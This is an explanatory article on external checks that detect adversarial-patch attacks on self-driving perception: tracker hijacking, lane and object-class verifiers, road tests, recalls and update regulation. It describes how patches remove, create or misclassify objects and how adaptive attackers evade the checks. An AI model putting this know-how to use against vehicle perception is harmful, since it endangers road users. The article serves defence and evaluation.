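# Adding an external check to a perception model instead of retraining it

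## How camera perception fails and where a check can be attached

An automated vehicle relies on its perception system, the software that identifies what is around it, to decide how to drive. The central part of most perception systems is an object detector, a neural network that finds objects in a camera image or in the cloud of points that a laser scanner (lidar) measures. The detector gives each object a class, such as "car" or "person", and a bounding box that marks where the object is. An unusual scene can cause a detector to make mistakes, and so can an attacker with a printed pattern or a projector.

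One way to deal with this is to change the detector itself, for instance by training it on examples of attacks (adversarial training). Another is to leave the detector unchanged and add an external check, a separate component that tests the detector's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm when something does not fit. For example, an object labeled "person" might be moving at highway speed, or a second sensor might find nothing where the detector reports an object. The check's effectiveness depends on where it sits in the vehicle's software and which mistake it has to catch.

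### From image to driving decision

Suppose an automated vehicle is driving a short distance behind a car in the same lane. Its front camera records perhaps 30 images a second, and the detector processes each one separately. For the car ahead, the detector outputs the class "car", a confidence score, and the center coordinates, height and width of a box around the car. When it detects the car again in the next image, its output doesn't show that this is the same car.

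The tracker links the boxes across images. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker estimates each object's position and velocity and uses them to predict where its box will appear in the next image. It then matches the new boxes to its predictions by how much they overlap, and corrects its estimates. The resulting sequence of boxes for each object is called a track. Two counters protect the tracker against occasional detector errors. A new track starts only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive images, and an existing track ends only after a longer run of images without a match. At 30 images a second, the paper follows earlier work in requiring 6 images (0.2 seconds) to start a track and 60 images (2 seconds) without a match to end one.

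The planner takes the tracks, predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and a speed. If the car ahead is slowing, the planner slows too. An object's class matters as much as its position at this stage. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and reported that its software gave each object a likely goal based on its class. A "vehicle" in a travel lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. A control layer turns the finished plan into steering, throttle and braking. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception feeds these later layers with little or no human oversight, so a perception error can grow as it passes through them and affect how the car moves.

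Some current vehicles do not keep these stages separate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that, according to a Waymo vice president, competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Waymo is not a neutral source on its competitors, but the trend matters here because many external checks have nothing to test when a model outputs no boxes or tracks. In Waymo's own design, a learned model proposes trajectories and, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable. The layer applies the idea of an external check at a later stage, to the planned path instead of the detected object.

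### What an attacker can do

Most attacks in this field use an adversarial patch, a pattern confined to one region of the scene that causes a model to make mistakes. The attacker can print it as a sticker, project it, or show it on a screen mounted on the back of a car. The attack changes only the light that reaches the camera, not the vehicle's computers.

A removal attack hides a real object from the detector. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian who disappears from the detector's output, so the vehicle may hit them. In a creation attack, the detector reports an object that does not exist, and the vehicle may stop for no reason. In misclassification, the detector still reports a real object but gives it the wrong class. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) uses the example of a detector that labels a car ahead as a person,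 which makes the vehicle behind brake hard on a highway.

The tracker blunts some of this. Because it holds on to a track for 60 images, a patch that only erases the box of the car ahead has to succeed 60 times in a row before the car is gone for the planner. Jia and colleagues point out that even a 98% success rate per image is not enough. (If each image were an independent trial, 60 successes in a row at 98% would happen about 30% of the time.)

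The paper's own attack, tracker hijacking, exploits the tracker's error correction. For a single image, an adversarial patch erases a car's true box and produces a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps enough with the tracker's prediction to count as the same car, so the track takes on a sideways velocity that the car does not have. When the detector recovers in the next image, the true box may be too far from the deflected track to match it. The track then drifts on without a car for up to two seconds, while the real car has no track until the detector has found it six times. If the patch is on the car ahead, the lane appears free to the following car's planner for 200 milliseconds, which may lead to a crash. If the patch is on a car parked at the roadside, the false track moves into the lane and can force an emergency stop.

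Jia and colleagues tested hijacking attacks on 20 clips of recorded driving. When they attacked three consecutive images, hijacking succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed at the detector alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. But they altered stored video digitally, and a sticker on a moving car has to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

### Failures without an attacker

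A faulty sensor is easier to handle than an unfamiliar scene, at least when the vehicle's self-diagnosis detects the fault. In the Uber vehicle, a sensor operating error could make the automated system disengage immediately and sound an alert to the operator. An unfamiliar scene triggers no such response. On the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, the system reported no sensor or system failure.

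In the data that the NTSB published, the pedestrian's classification kept changing. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The system detected her by radar 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the lidar classification went from "other" to "vehicle", alternated between the two several times, changed to "bicycle" and returned to "other". Each change made the software discard her tracking history, and it treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. These classifications came from radar and lidar, so the crash should not be called a camera detector failure. But unstable classifications that ruin later predictions can occur with any sensor, and a check could test the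 output for that pattern.

Other failures happen after detection. On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the defect to the prediction of the towed truck's motion and mentions no missed detection. A check that tested only whether the detector had found the truck and labeled it correctly might well have raised no alert.

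### Where a check can sit

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, separates defenses that change how a model learns from defenses that act while it runs. It divides the runtime defenses into those that work on the model's input and those that work on its output. External checks fit this division fairly well, but many also use a second model or a second sensor, which provides a third place to attach a check.

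A check *before the detector* works on the camera image. *AD²* (2026), designed for end-to-end driving systems, compares the overlapping views of three cameras across two successive moments, because an attack should disturb the agreement between them. Such a check has access to the pixels, including those of the patch, and can work even when the detector reports nothing. However, it cannot determine whether an odd texture caused a detection error, because it does not have the detector's output. Man and colleagues also object that input-based defenses tend to fit one way of producing the disturbance, so a new type of attack requires a new defense.

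A check *on the output* uses the model's classes, boxes and tracks, but no pixels. PercepGuard, by Man and colleagues, tests whether an object moves as its assigned class should. Such a check works the same way whether a sticker or a projector caused the wrong class. Output checks suit misclassified objects much better than missing ones. *TRIM* (2026), which deals with monitors for lidar detectors, notes that an overlooked object may leave no candidate detection at all, not even one with a low confidence score.

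A check *beside the detector* has its own view of the scene, so it can detect removal attacks. VOGUES uses a separate network to look for parts of objects, such as wheels or limbs. If it finds a person's limbs where the detector and tracker report nobody, something is wrong. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that creation attacks defeat it, because a projected pedestrian can look real even to a human. A depth sensor might settle such a case, but only if the vehicle has one. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues name Tesla's driving systems as the leading example of a design that deliberately omits lidar and radar.

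### Three different claims about training

Papers often advertise external checks as needing no retraining. This can mean that the detector's weights stay unchanged, that the check works with any detector, or that the check itself needs no training.

PercepGuard, VOGUES and most other published checks leave the detector's weights unchanged, but that doesn't mean they will work with another detector. Some of the monitors that *TRIM* discusses read the detector's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These monitors don't change the detector, but they depend on its internal structure, so a manufacturer who replaces the detector would have to fit the monitor again.

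A check that needs only boxes and classes avoids this dependence and is usually called "model-agnostic". *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025) is one example, although it is meant for comparing detectors in service, not for catching attackers. It measures whether a detector's boxes stay in place under harmless changes to the image, and it needs no labeled data. A model-agnostic check can still work better with some models than with others. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. Results varied across the 30 pairings tested, and part of the paper covers how to choose a good one.

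An external check may itself need training. PercepGuard uses a recurrent network trained on how each class moves, VOGUES trains a network to verify the behavior of parts over time, and *AD²* is a supervised classifier. Chen and colleagues say that their method requires no additional training, but this is true only if the vehicle already runs a suitable segmentation model. Otherwise, somebody has to train one first, and Chen and colleagues themselves used models fine-tuned on the driving dataset they tested on.

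### How to read the results

A detection rate means little unless one knows what the attacker knew. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the most damaging pattern directly. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows about the check and designs the pattern to evade it. Man and colleagues test the two situations separately. In an abstract, "white-box" may refer to the detector alone. Chen and colleagues give their attacker full access to a model, but their figures are for attackers who ignore the check, since each attack in their main experiment targets one model of the pair and does not try to keep the two in agreement.

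Most checks compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues score the agreement between the two models from 0 (they agree on no object) to 1 (they agree on all of them), and treat a score below the threshold as an attack. On their data, a threshold of 0.75 would also flag clean images, and a threshold of 0.2 would miss attacked images.

At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. The table uses invented numbers for a check that judges 1,000 clean tracks and 10 attacked ones.

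| Threshold setting | Alarms on 10 attacked tracks | Alarms on 1,000 clean tracks | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few alarms | 6 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Middle | 9 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| Many alarms | 10 | 200 | 100% | 20% |

In the middle row, 50 of the 59 alarms are false, even though both percentages look good, because they are percentages of very different groups. In the top row, more than half of the alarms are genuine, but four attacks are missed. A false positive rate of 5% is realistic, since Man and colleagues report that rate for PercepGuard on real driving video.

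The AUC summarizes a check's performance in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues report more than 0.85 for all 30 of their pairings and more than 0.95 for most. The AUC is useful for comparing checks before choosing a threshold, but a vehicle runs at only one. Since nearly everything the vehicle meets is clean, only the part of the curve with very few false alarms matters in practice, and two checks with the same AUC can differ a lot in that part.

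## The case for adding a check to vehicles already on the road

A detector already in service is hard to change on its own because the tracker, prediction software and planner all use its output, and developers test them together. Retraining it means testing the whole chain again, so supporters of external checks would rather leave the detector unchanged and add a separate check.

Proponents of an external check argue that however an attacker produces the pattern, the result has to be one of a few false outputs, such as a lane line that does not exist, and a check can test for those. Xu, Ju and Wagner present one of the simplest checks of this kind in a 2021 workshop paper, *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, and take their results to suggest that it also works against "unknown threats". Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similarly broad claim in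 the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*, "A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems".

Another reason to add a check is that the carmaker may be unable to retrain the detector. If it buys its perception software from a supplier, it may have neither the detector's weights nor its training data. Xu and colleagues treat the lane detector as a black box, so their check can, in principle, stay in place when the supplier delivers a better detector.

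Supporters also point out that retraining a detector for robustness can make it less accurate on ordinary scenes, whereas a check leaves the detector's output unchanged unless it raises an alarm. And engineers can retrain a small check without changing the detector, which, Xu and colleagues write, "allows for quick security updates when new attacks arise".

### How the lane verifier works

A lane detector resembles an object detector, but it outputs lines instead of boxes. It assigns pixels in the camera image to lanes and returns a set of points for each lane, which the vehicle uses to steer. The attacker in the paper wants the vehicle to follow a lane line that does not exist. This is more dangerous than making all lines disappear, because a system that finds no lanes can detect the failure.

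Xu and colleagues split secure lane detection into two tasks. Finding the lanes is difficult, since their number and position vary from scene to scene. Verifying a lane is a yes-or-no question about a line that the detector has already found, and a much smaller network can answer it. The check handles each detected lane separately:

1. It fits a smooth curve, a third-degree polynomial, to the points of the lane.
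2. At each pixel along the curve, it calculates the slope and copies a row of image pixels that is centered on the curve and angled to match the slope.
3. It turns these rows level and stacks them, which produces a straightened picture of the lane, 128 by 40 pixels in size.
4. A small neural network classifies this strip as real or fake, and the check removes fake lanes before the rest of the driving software can use them.

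The straightening removes the effects of perspective and of bends in the road, so the network doesn't have to learn every shape a lane can take.

The check needs both lane locations and the camera image, although the researchers' conclusion describes it as "taking only lane locations as inputs". It uses the lane locations to choose where to cut the image, and the network then judges the pixels. The check is still independent of the lane detector's architecture, but an attacker who alters the image also alters the check's input.

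The network has two convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns such as the edge of a painted line, and one linear layer. The researchers also tried a purely linear model, but it missed between 88% and 97% of the fake lanes, so the check can only be simplified so far.

Training the check required no new labeling. The real examples were labeled lanes from TuSimple, a public dataset of images from a front-facing vehicle camera. For the fakes, Xu and colleagues generated curves that begin on a real lane and drift away from it with distance. None of these fakes depends on a particular attack method, which supports the claim that the check is attack-agnostic. But they also used adversarial training on the check, with a heavier penalty for missed fakes. They trained only this small model that way, which takes far less computation than doing the same for the large perception model.

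### What the detection rates mean

The tests ran LaneNet, a lane detector close to the best of its time, on the 2,782 test images of TuSimple. In the bounded attack, the attacker may change every pixel, but by no more than 8/255 of its range (about 3%). The researchers compare this to corrupted image data or a filter over the lens. In the patch attacks, the attacker may change a square of the image in any way. The square either stays at 100 by 100 pixels, like a patch on the lens, or shrinks with distance, like a patch of about three by three feet on the road.

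Without the check, the bounded attack completely replaced the real lanes with the attacker's. With the check, the system detected 96% of the fake lanes when the attacker ignored the check and 90% when the attacker tried to fool it too. For patches, it detected about 98% or more in all cases.

The paper gives the price as at most 5% of clean accuracy. This is the false positive rate under another name, because the check removes real lanes that it takes for fakes. It is also a setting that the researchers chose. They fixed the threshold so that the check would flag 5% of the real lanes in a validation set, and the rates in the actual tests lay between 3.9% and 5.3%. At LaneNet's speed of 27 images a second with the check running, a 5% rate would flag each real lane line more than once a second on average. A vehicle would probably need a stricter threshold, and the share of missed fakes then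 rises:

| Real lanes wrongly flagged | Bounded attack, check ignored | Bounded attack, adaptive | Fixed-size patch, adaptive | Variable-size patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% missed | 4.8% missed | 0.3% missed | 1.0% missed |
| 5% | 3.6% missed | 8.2% missed | 0.5% missed | 2.0% missed |
| 2% | 7.5% missed | 21.0% missed | 2.1% missed | 5.6% missed |
| 1% | 16.0% missed | 49.6% missed | 7.1% missed | 9.9% missed |

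At a false positive rate of 1%, the check misses half of the adaptive bounded attacks, although its AUC for them is 0.971. The results in the patch columns are much better, and patches are also the more realistic threat on a road.

But the patch attacks were weak even without the check. The researchers scored each attack by how much the lanes the detector found overlapped with the lanes the attacker wanted, where 1 is a perfect match. On the unprotected detector, the bounded attack reached 0.72, the fixed-size patch 0.21 and the variable-size patch 0.08. Xu and colleagues argue that even the patches can pull a vehicle out of its lane. To keep the patch tests stable, however, they gave the check the attacker's target curve instead of the one the detector found. The strip may therefore have contained a lot of plain road that was easy to recognize as fake.

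The adaptive attack was also limited, because the straightening step blocks the usual method of computing one pattern that fools both models. Xu and colleagues instead attacked the detector first and then the check, and pasted the second change back into the image. The second stage did not account for whether it was undoing the first. Repeating the two stages up to four times made the attack slightly less effective, and they list a better adaptive attack as future work.

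The claim that the check works with any lane detector is plausible given its design, but the researchers tested it only on LaneNet. They expect the results to carry over to other detectors because the leading ones use similar methods. They also trained and tested both models on the same dataset. All the attacks were digital changes to stored images, so the results don't show how well the check works with rain, worn paint or temporary markings at construction sites.

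### Changing the software of a fleet

The argument for a check depends on the assumption that changing the driving software is slow and risky. Recall reports are a good way to test this, since US manufacturers have to explain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, what went wrong and how they fixed it.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire on June 20, 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and no cones surrounded it. The robotaxi braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. The defect was that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox investigated, developed an update and released it to all 105 affected vehicles on July 15, less than four weeks after the incident.

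That speed weakens the claim that only a separate check can be updated quickly, but Zoox owns and operates all these vehicles. The argument for a check is stronger for a carmaker whose customers own the cars, because it has to deal with many hardware versions and with owners who postpone updates. If the detector comes from a supplier, the carmaker has to wait for the supplier too. But the check would reach those cars through the same update channel as a new detector, so it saves time in development and testing, not in delivery.

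The case also shows that data for retraining can be scarce. Retraining a model usually requires many correctly labeled examples of the situation it got wrong, along with enough of the old data to keep it from getting worse at everything else. Zoox searched its records for similar events and found no others. A company in that position has to stage or simulate examples, or use data from elsewhere. The recall report doesn't specify how Zoox solved this, or whether it retrained an existing model or added a new component. In a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the company described the update as "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations".

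A second recall is the best evidence for leaving working software alone. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its vehicles predict what other road users intend to do. The vehicles already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, with the new predictions, the system treated a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. The vehicle then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

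Engineers try to catch such faults with regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that everything still works, but this fault got through. The change was to the prediction software, but a new detector could cause the same kind of failure because it alters what the prediction software receives. An external check that raises no alarm could not, because it leaves the input to the later stages unchanged. Once it raises an alarm and removes an object or a lane, that input changes and the same kind of failure could occur.

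Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a fix outside its normal release schedule, validated it, and had it on all affected vehicles by November 17. In January 2026, further school bus incidents occurred in Austin, Texas, which the NTSB is investigating. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. Waymo replied that it had improved the vehicles' behavior significantly and had received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry has not established why the incidents continued. Still, an update that had passed the company's own validation did not end them, and a quick update to a check could also fail to fix the problem it was meant to solve.

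Some repairs also take much longer than the one at Zoox. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software because vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving there. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), the company was still working on a remedy and had stopped driving on US freeways after California barred it from the state's freeways. Zoox also tightened its rules for avoiding fire scenes before its update was ready. Operators thus restrict where their vehicles drive until a fault is repaired. A check that recognizes the dangerous situation could be a less drastic stopgap, and this may be its most convincing use in a fleet. But it would have to be ready before the repair, and neither company's recall report mentions such a check.

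### What the rules require for an update

US federal rules do not require a manufacturer to get approval before adding a check or replacing a detector. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technologies or vehicle systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the agency's safety standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. The manufacturer is responsible for the result of either change.

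Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. The central rule for later changes is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), which the European Union has made part of its own approval requirements. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, the EU has applied the rule to all new types of ordinary cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. For manufacturers that change approved characteristics of vehicles after registration, it has applied to new types since July 2022.

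Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to have a management system for software updates, and an authority certifies this system for up to three years at a time. For each update, the manufacturer has to work out:

- which other systems depend on the updated one;
- whether the update affects any system that the authority has approved;
- whether it will "add, alter or enable any functions" that the vehicle did not have, or had switched off, at approval;
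- whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

The manufacturer must document that an update has passed verification and validation. If a change affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the required documents, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority, which can accept the change as it stands or ask for a new test report. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

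The regulation lists both adding and altering a function, and it has no lighter procedure for an added check than for a replaced model. Switching on a check that the manufacturer installed earlier but left inactive also counts as enabling a function. A small component may well be easier to assess, because it affects fewer systems and leaves more of the old test results valid, but the manufacturer cannot assume this before the assessment.

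A defense against adversarial patches arguably also falls under Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems, would also apply to a lane verifier in a car that helps its driver steer, and it has its own chapters on system validation and software identification. Two industry standards cover the safety work behind an approval. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though no component has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles.

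The UN rules may become easier to meet for vehicles already in use. A 2026 proposal, summarized on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, would treat the software versions of registered vehicles separately from those of new ones and avoid duplicate tests where possible. This would help with every kind of update, so it wouldn't give checks an advantage over new detectors.

### Validating the check itself

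An external check is safety-relevant software too. If it can remove a lane or make the vehicle brake, a mistake by the check can cause an accident that the detector alone would not have caused. Someone has to show that this happens rarely enough in all the conditions the vehicle drives in. The TuSimple images cover only a small part of those conditions.

The check also uses computing time whether or not it raises an alarm. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the check took about 3 milliseconds and slowed LaneNet from 29.8 to 27 images a second. A car at 100 km/h travels about 8 centimeters in 3 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters by itself. The percentage slowdown is larger for a faster detector, though. The researchers estimate that a system running at 52.6 images a second would drop to 45.5, a loss of 13% instead of 9%. Adding a check is most attractive for older vehicles, but one whose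 computer is already close to its limit may not have the capacity to run it.

The two models are also not fully independent. Engineers can change the check without retraining the detector, but a new detector may draw lanes slightly differently, so the threshold that gave 5% false positives with the old detector may give a different rate. Engineers would need to test the check again with the new detector, even if they didn't need to retrain it.

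The remaining advantage is that a check needs less testing than a new detector, whose output might change for any object in any scene. When the check raises no alarm and its delay is harmless, the earlier tests of the driving software still apply. New tests can focus on how often it raises an alarm and what the vehicle does next. A developer could also run the check on real roads for months without acting on its alarms, to count the false ones.

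Nobody has yet demonstrated this saving with the lane verifier, which is a research prototype, as are PercepGuard and VOGUES. The closest production example is Waymo's onboard layer for verifying planned trajectories. Before a prototype could go into a vehicle, its developers would also have to decide how the vehicle should respond to an alarm. Xu and colleagues leave the safest response as an open question. Until it is answered, a manufacturer cannot validate the check, because the risk posed by a false alarm depends on how the vehicle responds.

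## Checking whether an object moves and is built like what it is called

The lane verifier examines one image at a time. A check on objects can also use their tracks, because a patch that makes the detector label a car as a person doesn't make the car move like a person. PercepGuard, the check by Man and colleagues, relies on this difference.

### Predicting the class from the track

Each box in a track consists of four numbers: x and y for its center, its height and its width. These numbers contain more information than one might expect. Cars tend to appear near the middle of a dashcam image, in fairly wide boxes. Pedestrians mostly appear at the sides, in narrow upright boxes that drift outward as the vehicle approaches. PercepGuard uses the numbers as follows:

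1. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, combines the new box with its summary of all earlier boxes.
2. A final layer turns the updated summary into a probability for each class, such as 78% for "car" and 5% for "person".
3. PercepGuard takes the most probable class and compares it with the detector's class.
4. If the two differ and the track has reached a minimum length, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

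Man and colleagues trained the network on BDD100K, a dataset of US dashcam videos. They used about 5,000 objects from five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. The training boxes were hand-drawn, but the test boxes came from YOLOv3, a common object detector, because a vehicle in traffic has only its detector's boxes. The network predicted the right class for 95% of unattacked objects, giving PercepGuard a false positive rate of 5%. On video from the driving simulator CARLA, the rate was 8%. They attribute the difference to YOLOv3, which was trained on real photos and drew worse boxes on simulated images.

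The network needed about five images to reach its full accuracy. The paper converts this to 0.17 seconds by assuming a camera that records 30 images a second. But both datasets had only five images a second, so the five images covered about one second of movement. A pedestrian walks about 1.4 meters in one second but less than 25 centimeters in 0.17 seconds, and the tests don't show whether the network could distinguish the classes from so little movement. One second is therefore the safer estimate. A tracker that starts a track after 0.2 seconds would pass the false "person" to the planner well before that, and the vehicle might already be braking when the alarm comes.

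### A "person" at 40 mph

In the main tests, the attacker wanted the detector to label a car as a person. Man and colleagues digitally placed square patches, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, on cars in videos scaled to 416 by 416 pixels. When the attacker did not account for PercepGuard, the detector misclassified 83% to 93% of the cars, and PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of these misclassifications.

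An adaptive attacker also has to make the track look like a person's. The easiest way is to keep the box in place and change its shape from wide to narrow. PercepGuard detected 98.74% of the adaptive attacks with the smallest patch, 90.33% with the middle one and 85.67% with the largest, which can cover the whole rear of most cars in the dataset.

Changing the shape works because the tracker measures movement relative to the camera. Suppose a vehicle follows a car at 40 mph at a constant distance. The car's box stays in the middle of the image and hardly changes in size. If an attacker makes the box narrow, the track looks the same as that of a pedestrian standing in front of a stopped vehicle, so the boxes alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

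The vehicle's own speed can. If the vehicle is traveling at 40 mph and the "person" ahead isn't getting any closer, the "person" must be traveling at 40 mph too. A real pedestrian standing 20 meters ahead would be only about 2 meters away one second later, and their box would have grown enormously. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network six more numbers per image: the vehicle's own velocity and the object's relative velocity, each in three dimensions. They trained and tested this version on CARLA data, with the largest patch and adaptive attackers who could also falsify some of the sensor readings:

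| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected | Objects misclassified without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Losing the speed sensor does much more harm than losing the lidar, which measures relative velocity. Without the lidar, the network can still estimate relative velocity from the boxes, because an object's box grows as the object gets closer, but the boxes don't reveal the vehicle's own speed. An attacker would need a device within a few centimeters of the speed sensor to falsify it, so the attacks in the bottom two rows are hard to carry out on a moving vehicle.

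Man and colleagues credit the speeds with raising detection from 85.67% to 99.35%, but the first figure comes from BDD100K with five classes and the second from CARLA with three (vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs). Some of the improvement may come from the change of data. The speeds also did not reduce false alarms, which stayed at about 8% in simulation.

The check depends heavily on the attacker being confined to a patch. In another test, the researchers assumed a projector strong enough to change over half of the image, everything except the sky. The attacker could then move the box as well as reshape it, and detection on BDD100K fell to 42.35%. On CARLA, where the network also had the speeds, detection was 96.91%.

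The paper's table for this test lists a 62.7% success rate for attacks on BDD100K, where success means that the detector gave the wrong class and PercepGuard raised no alarm. This figure is probably a mistake. Under the paper's own formula, the rate is the share of objects that the detector misclassified (88.08%) multiplied by the share of those cases that PercepGuard missed (57.65%), which gives about 51%. The same formula reproduces the paper's results for adaptive patches and for falsified sensors. The CARLA figure in the same table is also wrong, at 1.9% instead of 2.8%. Even with the correction, about half of the attacks on BDD100K would succeed.

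### Road tests and rival checks

Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard with real vehicles. They mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashcam. In some runs, they replaced the screen with a projector on the second vehicle's dashboard. They drove in a parking garage and on a campus street, using the street only at night because sunlight would have washed out the images from both devices. People drove both vehicles, and PercepGuard analyzed the recordings afterwards, using speeds from the dashcam's GPS receiver.

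PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the screen showed an ordinary picture of a person while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The researchers argue that a human driver could deal with errors in time at such low speeds, but a robotaxi has no human driver.

PercepGuard caught every adaptive attack on the road, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the screen was only large enough for the 20-pixel patch. PercepGuard had already detected 98.74% of the adaptive attacks of that size on BDD100K without using speeds. The researchers estimate that the 60-pixel patch would need a 120-inch screen costing perhaps $40,000. They also found that the physical patches made the boxes jump around more than in simulation, which made the attacks easier to detect.

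The network in the road tests had learned only from simulated driving. That worked for one truck and one camera, but less well for varied traffic. When the researchers trained the network on CARLA and tested it on BDD100K, 17% of unattacked objects raised an alarm. They advise against training PercepGuard on US data and using it in the UK, and suggest adjusting the network with a smaller set of local recordings. This is still a form of retraining, but of a much smaller model than the detector.

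Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with two older checks that examine each image separately. One of them, NIC, looks for unusual patterns in a neural network's internal activations. It did worse than PercepGuard in every test, but it is meant for models that classify whole images, so Man and colleagues had to cut out each object and classify it on its own. NIC also couldn't detect attacks that used ordinary pictures of people, since these produce no unusual activations.

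SCEME was the stronger competitor. It learns which objects and backgrounds normally occur together and flags an object that doesn't fit its surroundings. But in a single image, a car mislabeled as a person looks much like a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped vehicle. SCEME's results also varied with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard stayed above 98% detection at about 5% false positives. Man and colleagues combined the two approaches by feeding SCEME's description of each object over five images into a recurrent network. They got 98% detection with 3% false positives, although they tested only 200 attacked sequences.

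### Looking for wheels and limbs

PercepGuard can't detect removal attacks, since a missed object has no track. It also detected none of the tracker hijacking attacks, which drag an object's track away from the object, when Muller and colleagues tested it on BDD100K. The attacks moved a car's track 200 pixels to one side, as if the car were changing lanes, so the movement was normal for a car. Man and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the later test, had thought that PercepGuard might detect hijacking because it would be hard to fake believable movement with a patch fixed to an object.

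VOGUES, the check that Muller and colleagues propose, compares the parts of objects with their tracks in five steps:

1. One network finds the vehicles and pedestrians in the image and crops each of them. It does this independently of the detector.
2. A second network locates key points on each one, such as the bumpers and wheels of a car or the head and limbs of a person.
3. VOGUES draws a box around each set of parts and measures how much it overlaps with each tracked box of the same class. The overlap has to be at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.
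4. It then tries to pair every tracked box with exactly one set of parts, and raises an alarm if any box or set is left over.
5. If the pairing succeeds, a recurrent network predicts from earlier images where the parts should be now. VOGUES raises an alarm if their actual positions are too different.

A hijacked pedestrian fails the fourth step twice, because the track and the limbs are in different places and neither has a match. After a removal attack, the parts have no track, and after a misclassification, a set of car parts has no matching "car". The overlap rule catches a subtler attack, in which the attacker stretches a parked car's box until it blocks the lane. The box still contains all the car's parts but is much too large for them.

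The approach works only if an attack on the detector doesn't also fool the network that finds the parts, so Muller and colleagues chose models that rely on different image features. In their tests, the two models failed separately. VOGUES detected 99.49% of the digital attacks on pedestrians and 100% of those on vehicles. These rates were the same for hijacking, tracker suppression, misclassification and removal, which suggests that none of the attacks affected the search for parts.

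VOGUES detected 95 of the 101 physical attacks recorded on video, or 94.06%. The paper also gives 93.88%, which matches the rate for the hijacking videos alone (46 of 49). VOGUES detected all the attacks on pedestrians and about 91% of those on vehicles, and its misses included distant vehicles in the dark. The physical tests covered only hijacking and misclassification, because the researchers knew of no reliable physical demonstration of the other two attacks against cameras.

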